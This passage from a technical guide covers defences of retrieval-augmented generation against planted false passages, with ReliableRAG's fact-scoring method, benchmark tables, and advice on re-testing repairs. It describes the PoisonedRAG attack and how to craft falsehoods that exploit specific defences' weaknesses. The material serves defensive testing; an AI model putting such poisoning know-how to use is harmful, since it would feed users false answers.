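Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, address the questions that RobustRAG can't, those that need several facts. A language model first breaks each document into facts with three parts, such as (Marrowby Bridge, opened in, 1931). It then rates the credibility of each fact from 0 to 10 by considering whether the two things exist and whether the relation between them holds. Next, the system combines this rating with relevance to the question:

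reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

The model picks a fact that helps to answer the question from the highest-scoring ones, then adds others one at a time until the chain is complete. For the question about the mayor of Marrowby, the first link would be the opening in 1931 and the second would be the name of the mayor that year. The system builds several chains in parallel and passes the best ones to the answering model.

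Jiang and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, adding one false document per question. These are the exact-match percentages for Llama 3.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Plain RAG | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Document ratings in the prompt, low-rated documents removed | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
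| ReliableRAG, ratings by a model | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, ratings from the known labels | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

The last row is an upper limit, because the researchers set the ratings to 10 for Wikipedia documents and 1 for false ones, and no real system has such labels. When a model supplied the ratings, ReliableRAG beat the much simpler third system by 2 points on HotpotQA, which could be chance, and by 4 to 7 points on the other two sets. A second version, which gives the model the source documents instead of the short facts, did worse than the simple system on HotpotQA with all three models.

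The ratings depend on which facts the rating model learned in training. It can detect a false claim about Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize, but it has no basis for rating a claim about the year an obscure bridge opened. If it gives a low rating to a true claim that it did not learn, the system may drop the only correct source.

The system can extract and rate the facts in advance, which is practical for a fixed collection but takes a lot of computation for the live web. Building the chains then takes one model call per chain at each step. Jiang and colleagues found no benefit beyond four steps.

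### Checking the repair

The operator should rerun the original tests on the repaired system, starting with clean passages, because a repair that resists falsehoods may also reduce accuracy when nothing is wrong. The results by Zhou, Lee and colleagues include RobustRAG's keyword version with Mistral-Nemo, so it is possible to work out when the exchange is worthwhile:

break-even share = loss on clean passages ÷ (loss on clean passages + gain with a false passage)

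| Questions | Loss on clean passages | Gain with one false passage | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24 points | 23 points | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| MS MARCO | 10 | 20 | 33% |

On HotpotQA, RobustRAG raises overall accuracy only if planted passages are retrieved for more than half of all questions, and few operators face an attack rate near that. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a medical service might accept RobustRAG's lower accuracy on clean passages at a lower attack rate. The figures come from Zhou, Lee and colleagues, who were also testing a rival method, TrustRAG, which lost no accuracy on clean passages in their comparison. RobustRAG lost less accuracy in its own paper than in theirs, though on different questions.

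The other tests each need at least one additional measurement:

| Test to repeat | What to add after a repair |
|---|---|
| Closed-book and gold-only | How often the repair discards good passages and answers from memory |
| Noise | Distractors as well as unrelated text, with the gold passage always present |
| Level of detail | Broad questions, and questions that combine facts from two passages |
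| Misinformation | One true source against one false, and one true source against three false |
| Conflicts with memory | True corrections as well as false claims |

The detail test is easy to forget after a repair aimed at falsehoods. Reducing passages to keywords, claims or three-part facts removes much of the text that connected those pieces. RobustRAG's keyword version lowered GPT-3.5's score for short biographies from 77 to 59 out of 100, even without an attack. Answers to a question about how Marrowby came to have a bridge would probably get worse in the same way.

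When a repair filters passages, the tester should also count the true passages it removes. Suppose a filter receives 500 true passages for 200 questions and removes 40 of them, or 8 per cent. If 25 of the 40 contain facts that are also in the remaining passages, removing them does little harm. But if each of the other 15 was the only source for a different question, 7.5 per cent of the questions can no longer get a supported answer. The questions should concern invented or private facts, so that the model can't hide these losses by answering from memory. ReFilter doesn't remove passages, so the tester has to compare gold-only accuracy before and after installing it.

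The falsehoods in the final test should differ from those used to develop the repair. The tests of RobustRAG and TrustRAG both include planted passages modelled on PoisonedRAG, an attack in which a language model writes text to support a chosen wrong answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents a newer method for combining passages, uses the same attack by default, with one poisoned passage among eight. Good results on all three tests are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of falsehood, such as a typing error or a misleading omission. Eletter and colleagues set MIRAGE's thresholds on questions that were separate from the test questions but came from the same four question sets.

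To test a repair against deliberate misinformation, the tester should also write falsehoods that exploit its known weakness. For TrustRAG, that means several false pages with different wording, and for MIRAGE and ReliabilityRAG, a false claim that most of the passages share. Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked sound in the papers that introduced them. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared a range of attacks and defences and also concluded that existing defences don't provide robust protection.

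If the operator adjusts the repair after seeing these results, the next check needs new questions and new falsehoods.
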